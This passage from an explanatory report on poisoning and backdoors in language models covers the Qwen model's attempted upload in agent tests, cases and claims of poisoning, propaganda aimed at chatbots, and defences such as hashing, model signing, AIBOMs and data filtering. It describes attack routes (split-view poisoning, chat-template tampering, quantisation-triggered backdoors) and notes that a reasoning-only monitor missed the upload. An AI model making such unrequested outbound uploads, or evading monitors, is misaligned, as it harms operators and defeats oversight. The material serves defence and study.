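Here pᵢ is the share of replays that named host i. The entropy is 0 bits if every replay names the same host and 6 bits if all 64 name different ones. With 52 different hosts, it must be between about 5.2 and 5.6 bits, however the repeats were distributed. That is close to the maximum and far from the 0 bits that a backdoor with one built-in address would give.

It doesn't rule out every kind of backdoor. Microsoft's result applies best to backdoors with a single fixed response, and an attacker could train a model to upload data without always sending it to the same address. But such a backdoor would be little use for stealing data, since most uploads would go to hosts the attacker doesn't control. The storage address in the original attempt may not have worked either. Cornelißen writes that it didn't exist when the news site VentureBeat looked it up afterwards, although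 nobody knows whether it existed during the test.

The missing address creates a different risk because, as Le Recul points out, someone else could claim it. If a model tends to upload to unclaimed addresses, an outsider could register one and wait for uploads, much as a buyer of expired domains can supply pictures to an old image dataset. That tendency would then be a security flaw even though nobody had planted it.

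Other reviewers have also found no sign of intent. Le Recul reports that Vals AI, a company that tests models, noticed related behaviour in a smaller Qwen model but found no evidence that Qwen models maliciously send data to China. According to Bot Mutiny, a developer who had doubted Cohere's account reviewed the records Cohere released and found strong evidence that the model can invent suspicious addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

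Cohere competes with Alibaba and sells "sovereign" AI to governments, so it gains if they become wary of free Chinese models. In the same post, it called on governments to say whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models run on their own computers. This commercial interest is a reason to discount Cohere's more alarming interpretations, such as the attempted theft of credentials. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the upload attempt happened, because Cohere published the raw record and a script that others could run. But the record comes from Cohere's own machines, and none of that week's press reports included a comment from Alibaba.

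On this evidence, a training quirk is a better explanation than a backdoor. The most useful next step would be to run Qwen and several unrelated models through the same tasks hundreds of thousands of times, starting each run from the beginning with no prefilling. If the uploads clustered around some feature of the task, a backdoor would become more plausible.

A company running the model can take precautions before anyone knows whether a backdoor or a quirk caused the attempted upload. Wes recommends withholding broad autonomy from this model until someone has investigated further. Cornelißen recommends blocking agents' outgoing connections by default and logging the blocked attempts, since Cohere found out only because it looked at blocked calls. Blocking would stop an upload in either case. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning would have missed the attempt.

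### Official statements and company surveys

Some official and commercial sources describe poisoning as already common. In a case study in its 2026 guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre writes that joint reporting on AI data security confirmed that adversaries "are already poisoning AI training data". The joint reporting is apparently the 2025 information sheet that the Centre wrote with the NSA and others.

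The sheet doesn't support so strong a claim. Its closest statement, that "malicious actors employ data poisoning to corrupt the learning process", introduces a type of threat and gives no victim, date or dataset. For web data, the sheet relies on research by Carlini and colleagues on poisoning through expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots, and calls these methods "viable threats". That is a reasonable judgement about what attackers could do, but the later guidance seems to present it as something that has already happened. The agencies may know of secret cases, but neither document says so.

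The Centre also cites unnamed research from 2025 in which several organisations had been victims of poisoning. This may be a survey by IO, a company that sells a security compliance platform. IO surveyed 3,001 security managers in the UK and the US and reported that 26% of their organisations had suffered AI data poisoning in the previous year. Infosecurity Magazine covered the survey in *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks*.

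Taken literally, that is about 780 organisations in one sample, yet hardly any company has publicly described such an attack. Many ransomware attacks become public, even though their victims have the same reasons to keep quiet. To answer the question correctly, a manager would need to know that the organisation's training data contained harmful material and that somebody had put it there on purpose. Researchers struggle to establish either, even with full access to a model.

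Some respondents were probably thinking of something else, such as a prompt injection, a false document in a chatbot's knowledge base, or simply bad data. ISMS.online's *State of Information Security Report 2025* (2025), which presents the survey, lists data poisoning among "emerging concerns", a much weaker description than the press release's. The survey is decent evidence that security managers worry about poisoning, but a poor estimate of how often it happens.

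### Propaganda aimed at chatbots

The best-known suspected campaign is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages. They have few human readers but published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, suggested that the articles might be intended for AI crawlers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

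Researchers disagree about whether the Pravda network can get chatbots to repeat its false claims. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 of these claims, using neutral, leading and openly manipulative questions. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of 450 answers. Later that year, *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported a test of four chatbots in which only 5% of 416 answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites.

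Part of the difference comes from the questions. NewsGuard chose claims the network was known to promote, and two of its three wordings pushed the chatbot towards the false answer. Alyukov and colleagues found that references to the network appeared mostly on subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. They concluded that chatbots cite these sites because they find little else, and saw little sign of successful manipulation.

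Neither test shows that the propaganda changed any model's weights. A chatbot that links to a Pravda article has usually found it through a web search, so the false claim may disappear from its answers when the search results change. To test for an effect on training, researchers would have to turn search off and compare models trained with and without the articles.

In *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models*, Waight and colleagues (2025) found large amounts of Chinese state-coordinated news in public Chinese-language training data, and commercial models could reproduce distinctive phrases from it. When they trained an open-weight model further on such articles, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers to questions in Chinese than to the same questions in English.

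This is better evidence of an effect on models than anything published about the Pravda network, but it may not be a case of poisoning. China's government produced most of these articles to influence human readers, and developers collected them along with the rest of the Chinese web. Unless somebody wrote them to change a model, they count as unintended contamination. If the suspicion about the Pravda network's purpose is correct, it is an attempt at poisoning, but nobody has demonstrated that it affected training.

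### Protest poisoning

Some people openly try to poison models, usually because developers have used their work without permission. Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, makes small changes to an artist's pictures so that a model trained on them learns the wrong thing. For example, an altered picture of a dog may teach the model something about cats. People downloaded Nightshade about 250,000 times in the five days after its release in January 2024. In its makers' experiments, fewer than 100 altered pictures could distort how an image model drew a single concept. No developer has publicly reported a model damaged this way.

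Website owners use similar tactics with text. Zhang and colleagues found only one such page in a public pretraining dataset, and it is very unlikely to have affected any model trained on that dataset.

The internet company Cloudflare offers its customers a maze of machine-generated pages meant to waste the time of unwanted AI crawlers. It fills the maze with accurate scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation. These pages differ in purpose from false pages meant to change a model, though a developer's filters may not distinguish between them.

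### The record of real attacks

The public record is easier to judge if we distinguish three kinds of event. In a laboratory demonstration, researchers attack their own copy of a system. In an attempt, an attacker targets someone else's system, with no proven effect. A case counts as confirmed harm only if someone has traced damage to a deliberate act.

Nearly all the evidence about backdoors comes from laboratory demonstrations, including Minnich and colleagues' poisoned coding agents and Boisvert and colleagues' tampered recordings. Outside the laboratory, the best-documented cases involve older systems, insiders or ordinary malware.

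| Case | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's chatbot Tay, 2016 | Users got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day | Confirmed harm, though the role of training is unclear |
| Gmail's spam filter, 2017–2018 | Spammers reported huge amounts of spam as legitimate mail | Attempt |
| ByteDance, 2024 | An intern sabotaged the training of a research model | Confirmed harm |
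| An AI software library, 2024 | A tampered release installed cryptocurrency-mining malware | Confirmed harm, through ordinary software |
| Pravda network | Mass publication, possibly aimed at crawlers | Suspected attempt |
| Nightshade and similar tools | Artists and site owners publish misleading data | Attempt |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 2026 | A model tried to upload a test string | No known attacker |

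The Gmail case is the clearest example of outsiders trying to poison a working system. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, described at least four large campaigns between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers marked their own messages as "not spam", hoping the filter would learn to accept them.

Tay is harder to classify. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users, but several of the worst messages came from a feature that repeated what users typed. Making the chatbot repeat text would be closer to prompt injection than to poisoning.

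ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a model's training. It later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. The company denied rumours of much larger losses and said its commercial products were unaffected. The intern reportedly tampered with the training code rather than the data, so this was an attack on training but not data poisoning as defined here.

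In November 2024, a cryptocurrency trader reported losing about $2,500 after running ChatGPT-written code that sent the trader's wallet key to a fraudulent website. This may be the nearest thing so far to a case of contaminated training data harming a user. The website's owners clearly meant to steal from people, but nobody has shown that they also meant to get the site's address into a model, or that ChatGPT learned the address in training.

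So far, nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which a backdoor planted in a language model harmed its users. In August 2026, the news site Rest of World reported that no backdoor in a major Chinese model had been publicly documented. The Qwen incident two months later doesn't change that. A researcher at Origin looked for signs that a government had supplied its country's developers with a ready-made backdoor and found no public evidence of one.

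Origin did find well-documented political control of Chinese models. China's rules require generative AI to uphold "Core Socialist Values", and developers must give regulators lists of blocked keywords and a set of test questions before release. DeepSeek-R1's censorship persists when the model runs offline on a user's own machine, so it must be in the weights. Such models are deliberately shaped by or for a government, but anyone can detect this by asking about a banned subject.

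A hidden backdoor would be hard to find, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that there are none. Testers rarely happen upon an unknown trigger, and few victims would trace a leaked file back to a model's weights. But researchers and rival companies have strong reasons to look for a backdoor in a popular Chinese model, including the publicity they would get for finding one. Their failure so far is some evidence that widely used models don't contain crude backdoors, but very little evidence against a carefully hidden one in a model that only a few hundred people have downloaded.

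## Records, hashes and signatures, and what each proves

A backdoor may never show up in tests, so companies also check where their data and models came from and whether anyone has changed them since. These checks are exact, and most cost far less than testing a model's behaviour, but each proves only a narrow fact.

### Provenance, integrity, authenticity and attestation

When the contractor returns the router company's cleaned ticket file, the company can check four different things about it.

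| Term | What it means here | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | A record lists where the tickets came from and what the contractor did to them | That the record is complete and true, or that the original tickets were sound |
| Integrity | The file hasn't changed since the contractor finished it | That the file was sound at that moment |
| Authenticity | The file really comes from the contractor | That the contractor is honest and careful |
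| Attestation | The contractor signs a statement that two people reviewed every edit | That the statement is true, or that the reviewers would have noticed poison |

Some official documents use these words more loosely. The NSA and its partners quote a definition of data integrity as the degree to which people can trust data because of its provenance and lineage. The definition narrows to the absence of unexpected changes only for data in transit. A manager with the broad meaning in mind could think a passed integrity check shows that the data is trustworthy, when it shows only that nobody has altered it.

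### How the basic checks work

#### Hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, the file's hash. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 binary digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one, and guessing would take around 10⁷⁷ attempts. So if

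H(file received) = H(file expected)

the two files are almost certainly identical.

The check fails if an attacker can replace the expected hash as well as the file, so the company should keep the two in different places. A mismatch also doesn't show whether a change is harmful. If a website recompresses its photographs to make its pages load faster, their hashes change even though the pictures look the same, and a developer who discards every mismatch will lose them.

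#### Signatures

A digital signature protects the expected hash. The signer keeps a private key secret and shares a public key with anyone. A program combines the file's hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed this hash. The NSA and its partners recommend signing the original data and having each person who revises it sign the revision.

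Private keys can leak, and people who don't know the signer have to find out which public key belongs to them. Sigstore, a free signing service, reduces both problems by issuing a certificate that lasts only minutes and ties the signature to an account, such as an email address or an automated process on GitHub. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating datasets and models, describes how users check a file using this signature material and a public log. They still have to trust that the right person controlled the account when the file was signed.

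#### Append-only logs

An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones unnoticed. A simple version links each entry to the one before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ and entry n)

Changing entry 5 changes every hash from h₅ onwards, so anyone who kept a copy of a later hash can detect the change. If nobody outside the company has a copy, the company could rewrite the whole chain.

The NSA and its partners advise developers to store each lasting change to training data as a new entry and to check the database's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, they should abort the run and audit the database. At the router company, such a log would show that the contractor edited forty replies on a particular night, but somebody would have to read the replies to find out whether the edits were corrections or sabotage. The log should hold hashes of the tickets instead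 of their text, so that the company can erase a customer's ticket without breaking the chain.

#### Content credentials

Content credentials are signed records attached to a picture, video or other file. They can state who made it, which tools they used and how they edited it. According to the description that the NSA and its partners quote, this information alone doesn't show whether the content is true. For example, an artist could alter a picture with Nightshade and attach credentials that truthfully name the artist.

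Most pictures on the web have no credentials, and many sites remove credentials from uploaded files. A developer who accepted only pictures with credentials would lose most of the available data.

### One picture, hashed before or after the poisoning

Suppose a public dataset includes a photograph of a padlock, and the following happens:

1. In 2022 the dataset's publisher downloads the photograph, calculates its hash, and lists the web address, the caption and the hash.
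2. In 2024 the website's owner stops paying for the domain. An attacker buys it and puts a different picture at the same address, which is split-view poisoning.
3. In 2026 a developer downloads the picture and calculates its hash. It doesn't match the listed one, so the program discards the picture.

If the publisher has listed a hash and the developer checks the picture against it, the attack fails without anyone looking at the picture. Some datasets still don't list hashes.

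If the attacker already owned the website in 2022 and had altered the photograph before the publisher first visited, the publisher would hash the altered version. Four years later, the developer would download the same file, find that the hashes match, and train the model on the altered photograph. A signature on the list wouldn't help, because the publisher would have signed it in good faith. An append-only log would correctly show that nobody had changed the entry. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also warns that hashes and signatures compare data with its source and don't cover anything done to it before publication.

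#### Pages with no reference version

An ordinary web page has no published hash or approved version to compare it with. A change to the page isn't suspicious in itself, because its owner may have good reasons to rewrite it every week. A hash that the crawler makes at collection protects only against later tampering with the stored copy.

The NSA and its partners suggest relying on agreement between sources, for example by accepting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many different websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites. This is an obstacle for someone who buys a single expired domain, but much less of one for a group with as many websites as the Pravda network. The check would also exclude true information that only one site publishes, such as the manual for an unusual router.

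### Signing a whole model

A downloaded model is a folder of files, so its publisher has to sign all of them together. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the usual method. A program calculates a hash for every file and writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash. The publisher then signs the manifest. To verify the model, a user's program recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature.

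The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). OpenSSF is an industry foundation for open-source software security. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents the standard as a way to confirm that a model is authentic and that nobody has tampered with it.

Publishers don't always sign everything in the model folder. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and settings, which a signature on the weights alone doesn't cover. The attack is impossible if the publisher signs the complete release and the user verifies it whenever the model runs. According to the paper, this signing and verification is rare on open model hubs, where people treat templates as freely editable. The router company could therefore check a signature on its base model's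 weights and still load an altered chat template.

Signatures are still necessary when a hub is well protected. Kalu and Davis (2025) point out in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* that files often reach users through mirrors, company proxies, reuploads or physical transfer to isolated networks. A signature stays with the file along these routes, where the hub's access controls don't apply.

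Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature when someone uploads it, deploys it or uses it to train another model. Google says this lets every user trust the model, assuming nobody has compromised the servers that trained it. Even then, users can trust only that the model is the one the developer made. A model that the developer unknowingly trained on poisoned data would still have a valid signature.

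The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, describes three levels of signing. The first protects a single model. The second links signatures, so that a fine-tuned model's record refers back to its base model. At the third, publishers add statements that software can check against a company's rules, such as a ban on models without a named base. A proposal by Sharif would extend the chain from the training data to each output, but it is one person's draft, not an adopted internet standard.

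#### Registries of approved versions

The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to keep a registry of the model versions they have verified, tested and approved. If the router company stores a hash with each entry, its server can refuse to load any other version. This protects the company from a swapped file and from an update that the model's publisher properly signed but the company hasn't tested.

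A registry can't make up for a poor approval test. If the company misses a backdoor in the version it approves, the server will keep accepting that version.

### Miasma: malicious packages with valid attestations

Signed malware recently appeared in ordinary software. In June 2026, Miasma, a worm that steals passwords and spreads to other projects, infected JavaScript packages belonging to the software company Red Hat. Each infected package had a build attestation, a signed statement identifying the repository and automated process that produced it.

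Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the attack to a GitHub account compromised by malware in a code editor extension. According to Wiz's *Miasma* (2026), the account belonged to a Red Hat employee. On June 1 the attackers used it to add code to the company's repositories without code review. That code started an automated process that published infected packages under Red Hat's name.

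Two primary accounts confirm that the attestations were genuine. Wiz reports that the process published packages with valid attestations in the format of SLSA, a framework for recording and grading how software is built. Microsoft (2026) counts 32 infected packages across more than 90 versions and says they carried "authentic provenance signatures". Red Hat confirms the number of packages in its advisory but doesn't mention attestations.

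Microsoft calls the attestations "forged" when describing how the worm spread to other packages. The word seems to refer to misuse of stolen identities, not broken cryptography, because the worm obtained those attestations through Sigstore too.

Together, the packages averaged about 80,000 downloads a week. Red Hat says they weren't part of any product it had released. A customer who checked the attestation for the first infected packages would have learned, correctly, that they came from Red Hat's repositories and publishing system, but couldn't have learned from it whether Red Hat had meant to publish them.

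#### Stricter checks on attestations

Besides checking that an attestation is valid, a customer can check which branch (a separate line of work within a repository) the package was built from. Wiz's list of the malicious changes shows that the attackers put them on newly named branches. A rule that accepted only packages built from the main branch would probably have rejected the malicious packages.

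That rule wouldn't have helped a month earlier, when a related worm infected 84 package versions from TanStack, another JavaScript project. SLSA (2026) explains that their attestations named the expected repository, process and main branch. Both of the runs that published the TanStack packages had failed, so an alert for packages published by failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes. The worm went on to infect more than 170 packages, including some from the AI developer Mistral.

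SLSA grades build systems by level. At level 2, a hosted service builds the software and signs the attestation. At level 3, the service must also keep builds from interfering with one another or accessing the signing key. The SLSA project says level 3 would have prevented the TanStack attack, in which malicious code from one build got into another. Level 3 would probably not have stopped the Miasma attack, because the attackers changed the source code and the publishing instructions. A rule requiring proof of code review might have stopped it.

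The same limits apply to models. Someone who controlled a developer's training servers could publish a backdoored model with a valid signature and an accurate record of which servers built it.

### Rebuilding the file independently

A user who doesn't want to rely on the publisher's statement can repeat the build. If a build is reproducible, anyone who follows the same steps gets an identical file, so a mismatch is a sign of tampering. According to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026), more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, pass continuous tests of this kind.

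Repeating the training of a large model would cost millions of dollars. Repeating quantisation, which stores a finished model's weights at lower precision, is much cheaper. People who run models on their own computers usually download a quantised copy, which may use about 4 bits per weight instead of 16. Often a third party made that copy. The developer's signature covers only the original weights, and if the third party signs the smaller file, that signature shows who made the file but not whether it is faithful to the original.

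Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantised models. They excluded two that had no usable weight file. None of the other 198 recorded everything needed for an exact rebuild. The format has no field for the build environment, which includes the compiler and its settings, and no repository described it anywhere else.

The environment matters because computers round their results. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. If it rounds after multiplying, it gets 1.02 − 1.02 = 0. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 1.0201 − 1.02 = 0.0001. Compilers differ on when to round, and a tiny difference can change which values the quantising program stores.

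In a trial on four repositories, the published information wasn't enough to reproduce any of the main 4-bit files. Once Liu and Tsai supplied the rounding setting and, for some models, a missing part of the recipe, seven of eight files matched exactly on ordinary PC processors. One compiler setting, which isn't the default, gave identical results on all the machines they tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06%, so publishers could adopt it with almost no loss of quality.

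An exact match proves that the small file is a faithful conversion of the original weights, but not that the original is safe. An attacker can design a full-sized model to turn harmful when someone quantises it, and an independent rebuild would reproduce the harmful version exactly.

### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) lists the datasets, models and software used to build a system. Its two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, began as ways to list the parts of ordinary software and now also have fields for models and datasets.

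People don't agree on what a bill of materials must contain. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries have published 48 "minimum elements" but say they are not mandatory. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue that an optional list can't serve as a minimum. They also find some entries, such as "security controls", too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently.

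#### A truthful bill with a poisoned source

Suppose the accurate, signed bill for the router company's base model names one of the 2026 Common Crawl releases in which Zhang and colleagues found deliberately false pages. The company couldn't learn about those pages from the bill, because a list of sources doesn't show whether they are sound.

A bill of materials becomes useful when someone reports a problem. If researchers discover poisoned examples in a small dataset of programming exercises, the company can search its bills for that dataset and find every affected model in minutes. A report about Common Crawl would be much harder to act on, because the search would return nearly every large language model and the company wouldn't know whether each developer's filters had removed the false pages. The bill would have to identify the exact release and link to a list of the pages that remained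 after filtering.

### How many people sign models and list their parts

Some publishers now sign their models routinely. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has used OMS to sign all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. But nobody seems to have published what share of the models on public hubs are signed. A publisher's signature also has no effect unless the operator checks it, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) says operators still have to arrange those checks by hand when their servers download models.

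Ordinary code gives a rough idea of how slowly signing can spread. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on only 17.59% of 5.87 billion recorded source code changes.

Adoption of bills of materials is more advanced for ordinary software. ENISA's *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026), a survey of 334 organisations by the EU's cybersecurity agency, found that 78% had started using them, though only 9% had a mature, automated process. CycloneDX was the format used by 44% and SPDX by 29%. Most respondents were large organisations, and most were directly affected by an EU law that will require bills of materials, so adoption is probably lower among companies in general.

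There is no comparable figure for AIBOMs. In June 2026 the security company Snyk analysed AIBOM data from 3,044 customer accounts, but *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (Virtualization Review, 2026) notes that the data covers only customers who had completed an AIBOM scan, so it can't show how many companies never made an AIBOM. Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to use AIBOMs internally, but they call overall practice "nascent".

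Researchers can at least measure how much information public models provide for a bill. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an OWASP tool to generate bills for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool scores completeness out of 100 by adding five parts:

points for a part = weight of the part × fields present ÷ fields in the part

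It then deducts up to a quarter of the total if important fields are missing. The average score was 54, which somewhat overstates how well the models are documented, because every bill got the full 20 points for basic fields such as the format's version number. The part on datasets, limitations and similar matters, worth 30 points, was only 19.5% complete on average.

About 39% of these models named a dataset. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) looked at all 1.92 million models in an earlier collection, including those that hardly anyone uses, and found that 7.1% declared their training datasets and 29.6% a base model. The two studies counted in different ways, but popular models seem to be better documented, although most of them still name no dataset that a buyer could look up.

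### Proving which data trained a model

Users of a bill of materials normally have to trust the developer's word. Researchers have tried three main ways to replace that trust with proof that a particular set of data produced a particular set of weights.

#### Repeating parts of the training

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed that developers save the weights at regular intervals during training, along with the order of the data. A verifier picks some of these intervals, repeats the training for each one and checks that the result is close to the next saved weights.

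This costs much less than repeating the whole run. Suppose a developer hides 250 poisoned documents from the record, scattered at random over a run of 1,000 equal segments. About 22% of the segments will contain at least one. If the verifier repeats k randomly chosen segments, the chance of picking an affected one is about

1 − (1 − 0.22)ᵏ

which reaches 95% at k = 12. Repeating 1.2% of Olmo 3's training would cost around $33,000 at the rental prices its developers quote. The developer would also have to store 1,000 copies of the model. For 32 billion weights at two bytes each, that comes to 64 terabytes, and training can't restart from a saved point without further data.

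A verifier who picks an affected segment may still miss the problem. Different chips round differently, so repeating an honestly recorded segment won't give exactly the same weights, and the verifier has to allow some tolerance. One missing document among thousands might change the weights by less than this tolerance. The verifier also needs to see the training data, which many developers would refuse to show.

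A dishonest developer can exploit the tolerance. Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022 that a developer who had trained on a particular example could sometimes construct a plausible record that omitted it, by finding other examples that changed the weights in almost the same way. Such a record therefore can't prove that the developer didn't use a particular document.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, describes a method that makes cheating harder. The developer must commit in advance to the random number that determines the order of the data. The verifier also tests each saved model on the data it was supposedly just trained on, because models briefly do unusually well on recent examples. The method is good at exposing large omissions from the record, but a few hundred hidden documents would be much harder to find.

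#### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. Erfan and colleagues list several research tools that use such hardware for AI. One, AICert, ties the hashes of the datasets and the training settings to the resulting model. Another, Atlas, combines protected areas with public logs to record how a model was made.

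Hardware avoids repeating the training and can keep the data private. But the buyer has to trust the chip's maker, and every machine in a large training run would need the protection. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) concludes that current approaches lack an efficient way to bind attestations about training data to the finished model.

#### Cryptographic proofs

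A zero-knowledge proof can show that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data. In 2024 Abbaszadeh and colleagues demonstrated one for training a neural network. Anyone can check the proof in a fraction of a second, but producing it took at least 15 minutes for each training step of an image model with about 10 million weights. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. The larger Olmo 3 model has about 3,000 times as many weights as that image model.

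All three approaches are mainly useful against a developer who lies about the training data. Even a perfect proof wouldn't show whether the data was sound, and neither would an exact reproduction of the model's weights.

### Routes of attack and the controls that apply

In the table, "stops" means the control blocks the attack if someone applies it in time, and "reveals" means it helps people discover or trace the attack later.

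| Route of attack | Stops it | Reveals it | Misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new domain owner replaces a listed picture | A hash in the list, checked on download | The publisher's periodic checks of listed files | A signature on a list that has no hashes |
| Someone poisons a picture before the publisher hashes it | None of these controls | A provenance record, once someone reports the source | Hashes, signatures and logs |
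| Someone adds a false comment to a web page | None of these controls | A record of collected pages, once someone reports the comment | A hash made at collection |
| An insider edits the ticket file after export | A hash or signature check before training | An append-only log of changes | A bill that names only the file |
| Someone swaps a model on a mirror | The publisher's signature, or a registry with hashes | Comparison with the original | A bill without hashes |
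| Someone alters a chat template | A signature on the whole folder | Comparison with the original template | A signature on the weights alone |
| A third party tampers with a quantised copy | An exact independent rebuild before use | The same rebuild, done later | Signatures by the original developer or the third party |
| A publisher releases its own backdoored model | None of these controls | A bill that helps trace copies, once someone finds the backdoor | Hashes, signatures and exact rebuilds |
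| Attackers take over a publishing system | In some cases, isolated builds or rules on branches and code review | Independent rebuilds and alerts on failed runs | A valid signature or build attestation |
| A developer hides some of the training data | Trusted hardware, if it covers the whole run | Repeating parts of the training, if the omission is large enough | A bill based on the developer's word |

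## Screening data and scanning models

A poisoned model can have a valid signature, so somebody also has to check the content of the data and the behaviour of the model. The router company has to choose which tickets to train on, check whether its downloaded model has a backdoor, and decide how much the assistant can access in case both checks miss something.

### Filtering the training data

#### Anomaly detection

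An anomaly detector scores each training example by how much it differs from the rest, and the developer removes the examples with the highest scores. A simple detector measures perplexity, which rises when a string of random characters interrupts an ordinary sentence. Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a detector that uses a model already trained on the suspect data. Let h(x) be the numbers that the model calculates internally for example x, and v the direction in which those numbers vary most. Then

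score(x) = ((h(x) − average h) · v)²

Poisoned examples that share a trigger tend to lie far out in this direction. The developer guesses how many examples are poisoned, then deletes 1.5 times that many, starting with the farthest out.

Suppose 100 of the router company's 100,000 tickets are poisoned, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the clean ones. It flags 90 poisoned tickets and 999 clean ones. Most of the alarms are false, but the company can delete every flagged ticket and lose only about 1% of its data. The ten poisoned tickets that remain may be too few to matter. Cutting the poisoned examples from 100 to ten in a set this large lowers the attack success rate from 86% to about 7%, according to the formula Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama experiments.

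An attacker who expects the filter can plant more tickets or make them look more ordinary. Deleting unusual tickets also removes reports of rare faults, which the assistant needs to know about.

Developers also screen examples for harmful content. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, meaning it behaves in ways its developer doesn't want.

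#### Deduplication

Deduplication limits an attacker who posts the same text many times. If 250 poisoned documents are identical, removing duplicates leaves one. To find near-duplicates, a program can break each document into overlapping runs of five words and calculate

similarity = runs in both documents ÷ runs in either document

Two 100-word tickets each contain 96 five-word runs. If they share only one ten-word passage, they have six runs in common out of 186 distinct runs, a similarity of about 3%. Developers usually delete only documents that are mostly the same, so they would keep both. An attacker can therefore repeat a short trigger in hundreds of documents by varying the text around it.

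#### Agreement between sources

The NSA and its partners' suggestion of accepting only what several websites agree on depends on those sites being independent. If each of three sources has a 5% chance of carrying a false claim, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three carry it is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125%

If one owner runs all three, or two of them copy the third, the chance stays close to 5%. A developer should count separate owners and original texts instead of web addresses. The router company could exclude a fix from training unless two support agents had each worked it out independently or it matched the product manual.

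#### Models that vote

A developer can also limit the effect of poisoned data without finding it. In the method Levine and Feizi described in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), the developer splits the data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes the models' most common answer. The developer assigns each example to a part using only the example itself, such as by its hash, so adding one example can't move any others.

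Suppose the company trains nine models this way to answer a yes-or-no question, whether a customer should keep the firewall on. Seven say yes and two say no. A poisoned ticket affects only the model trained on its part, so in the worst case it turns one yes into a no:

| Parts with a poisoned ticket | Yes | No | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | Yes |
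| 3 | 4 | 5 | No |

Two poisoned tickets can't change the answer, whatever they contain. In general, m poisoned examples can't change it if the winner leads by more than 2m votes. None of the other filters can provide such a proof, but it shows only that the poison didn't change the answer. The answer could still be wrong because the clean tickets may have been wrong.

For the guarantee to cover 100 poisoned tickets, the winner has to lead by at least 201 votes, so the company would need at least 201 models, each trained on fewer than 500 of its 100,000 tickets. Models trained on so little data would be less accurate and would disagree more often, which shrinks the lead. The company could get more protection from the method by giving each supplier its own part of the data, because a dishonest contractor would then control only one vote, however many tickets they altered.

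Voting also works best when the models choose from a short list of answers, because nine chatbots rarely write the same paragraph. And if the company fine-tunes all nine from the same downloaded model, a backdoor in that model could affect every vote.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A tester who knows the trigger can find a backdoor with one prompt. Without it, the tester has to guess. If the trigger is eight random lowercase letters, the number of possibilities is

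26⁸ = 208,827,064,576

or about 209 billion. At 1,000 prompts a second, trying them all would take more than six and a half years. A million random guesses would have about a 1 in 209,000 chance of including the right one. The tester also doesn't know that the trigger has eight letters, or that it is a string of letters at all.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists other possible triggers, including a combination of ordinary subjects, a particular tool's description, and circumstances that build up over several turns of a conversation. A tester who tries the model only in a chat window would never create some of these conditions.

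### Microsoft's scanner

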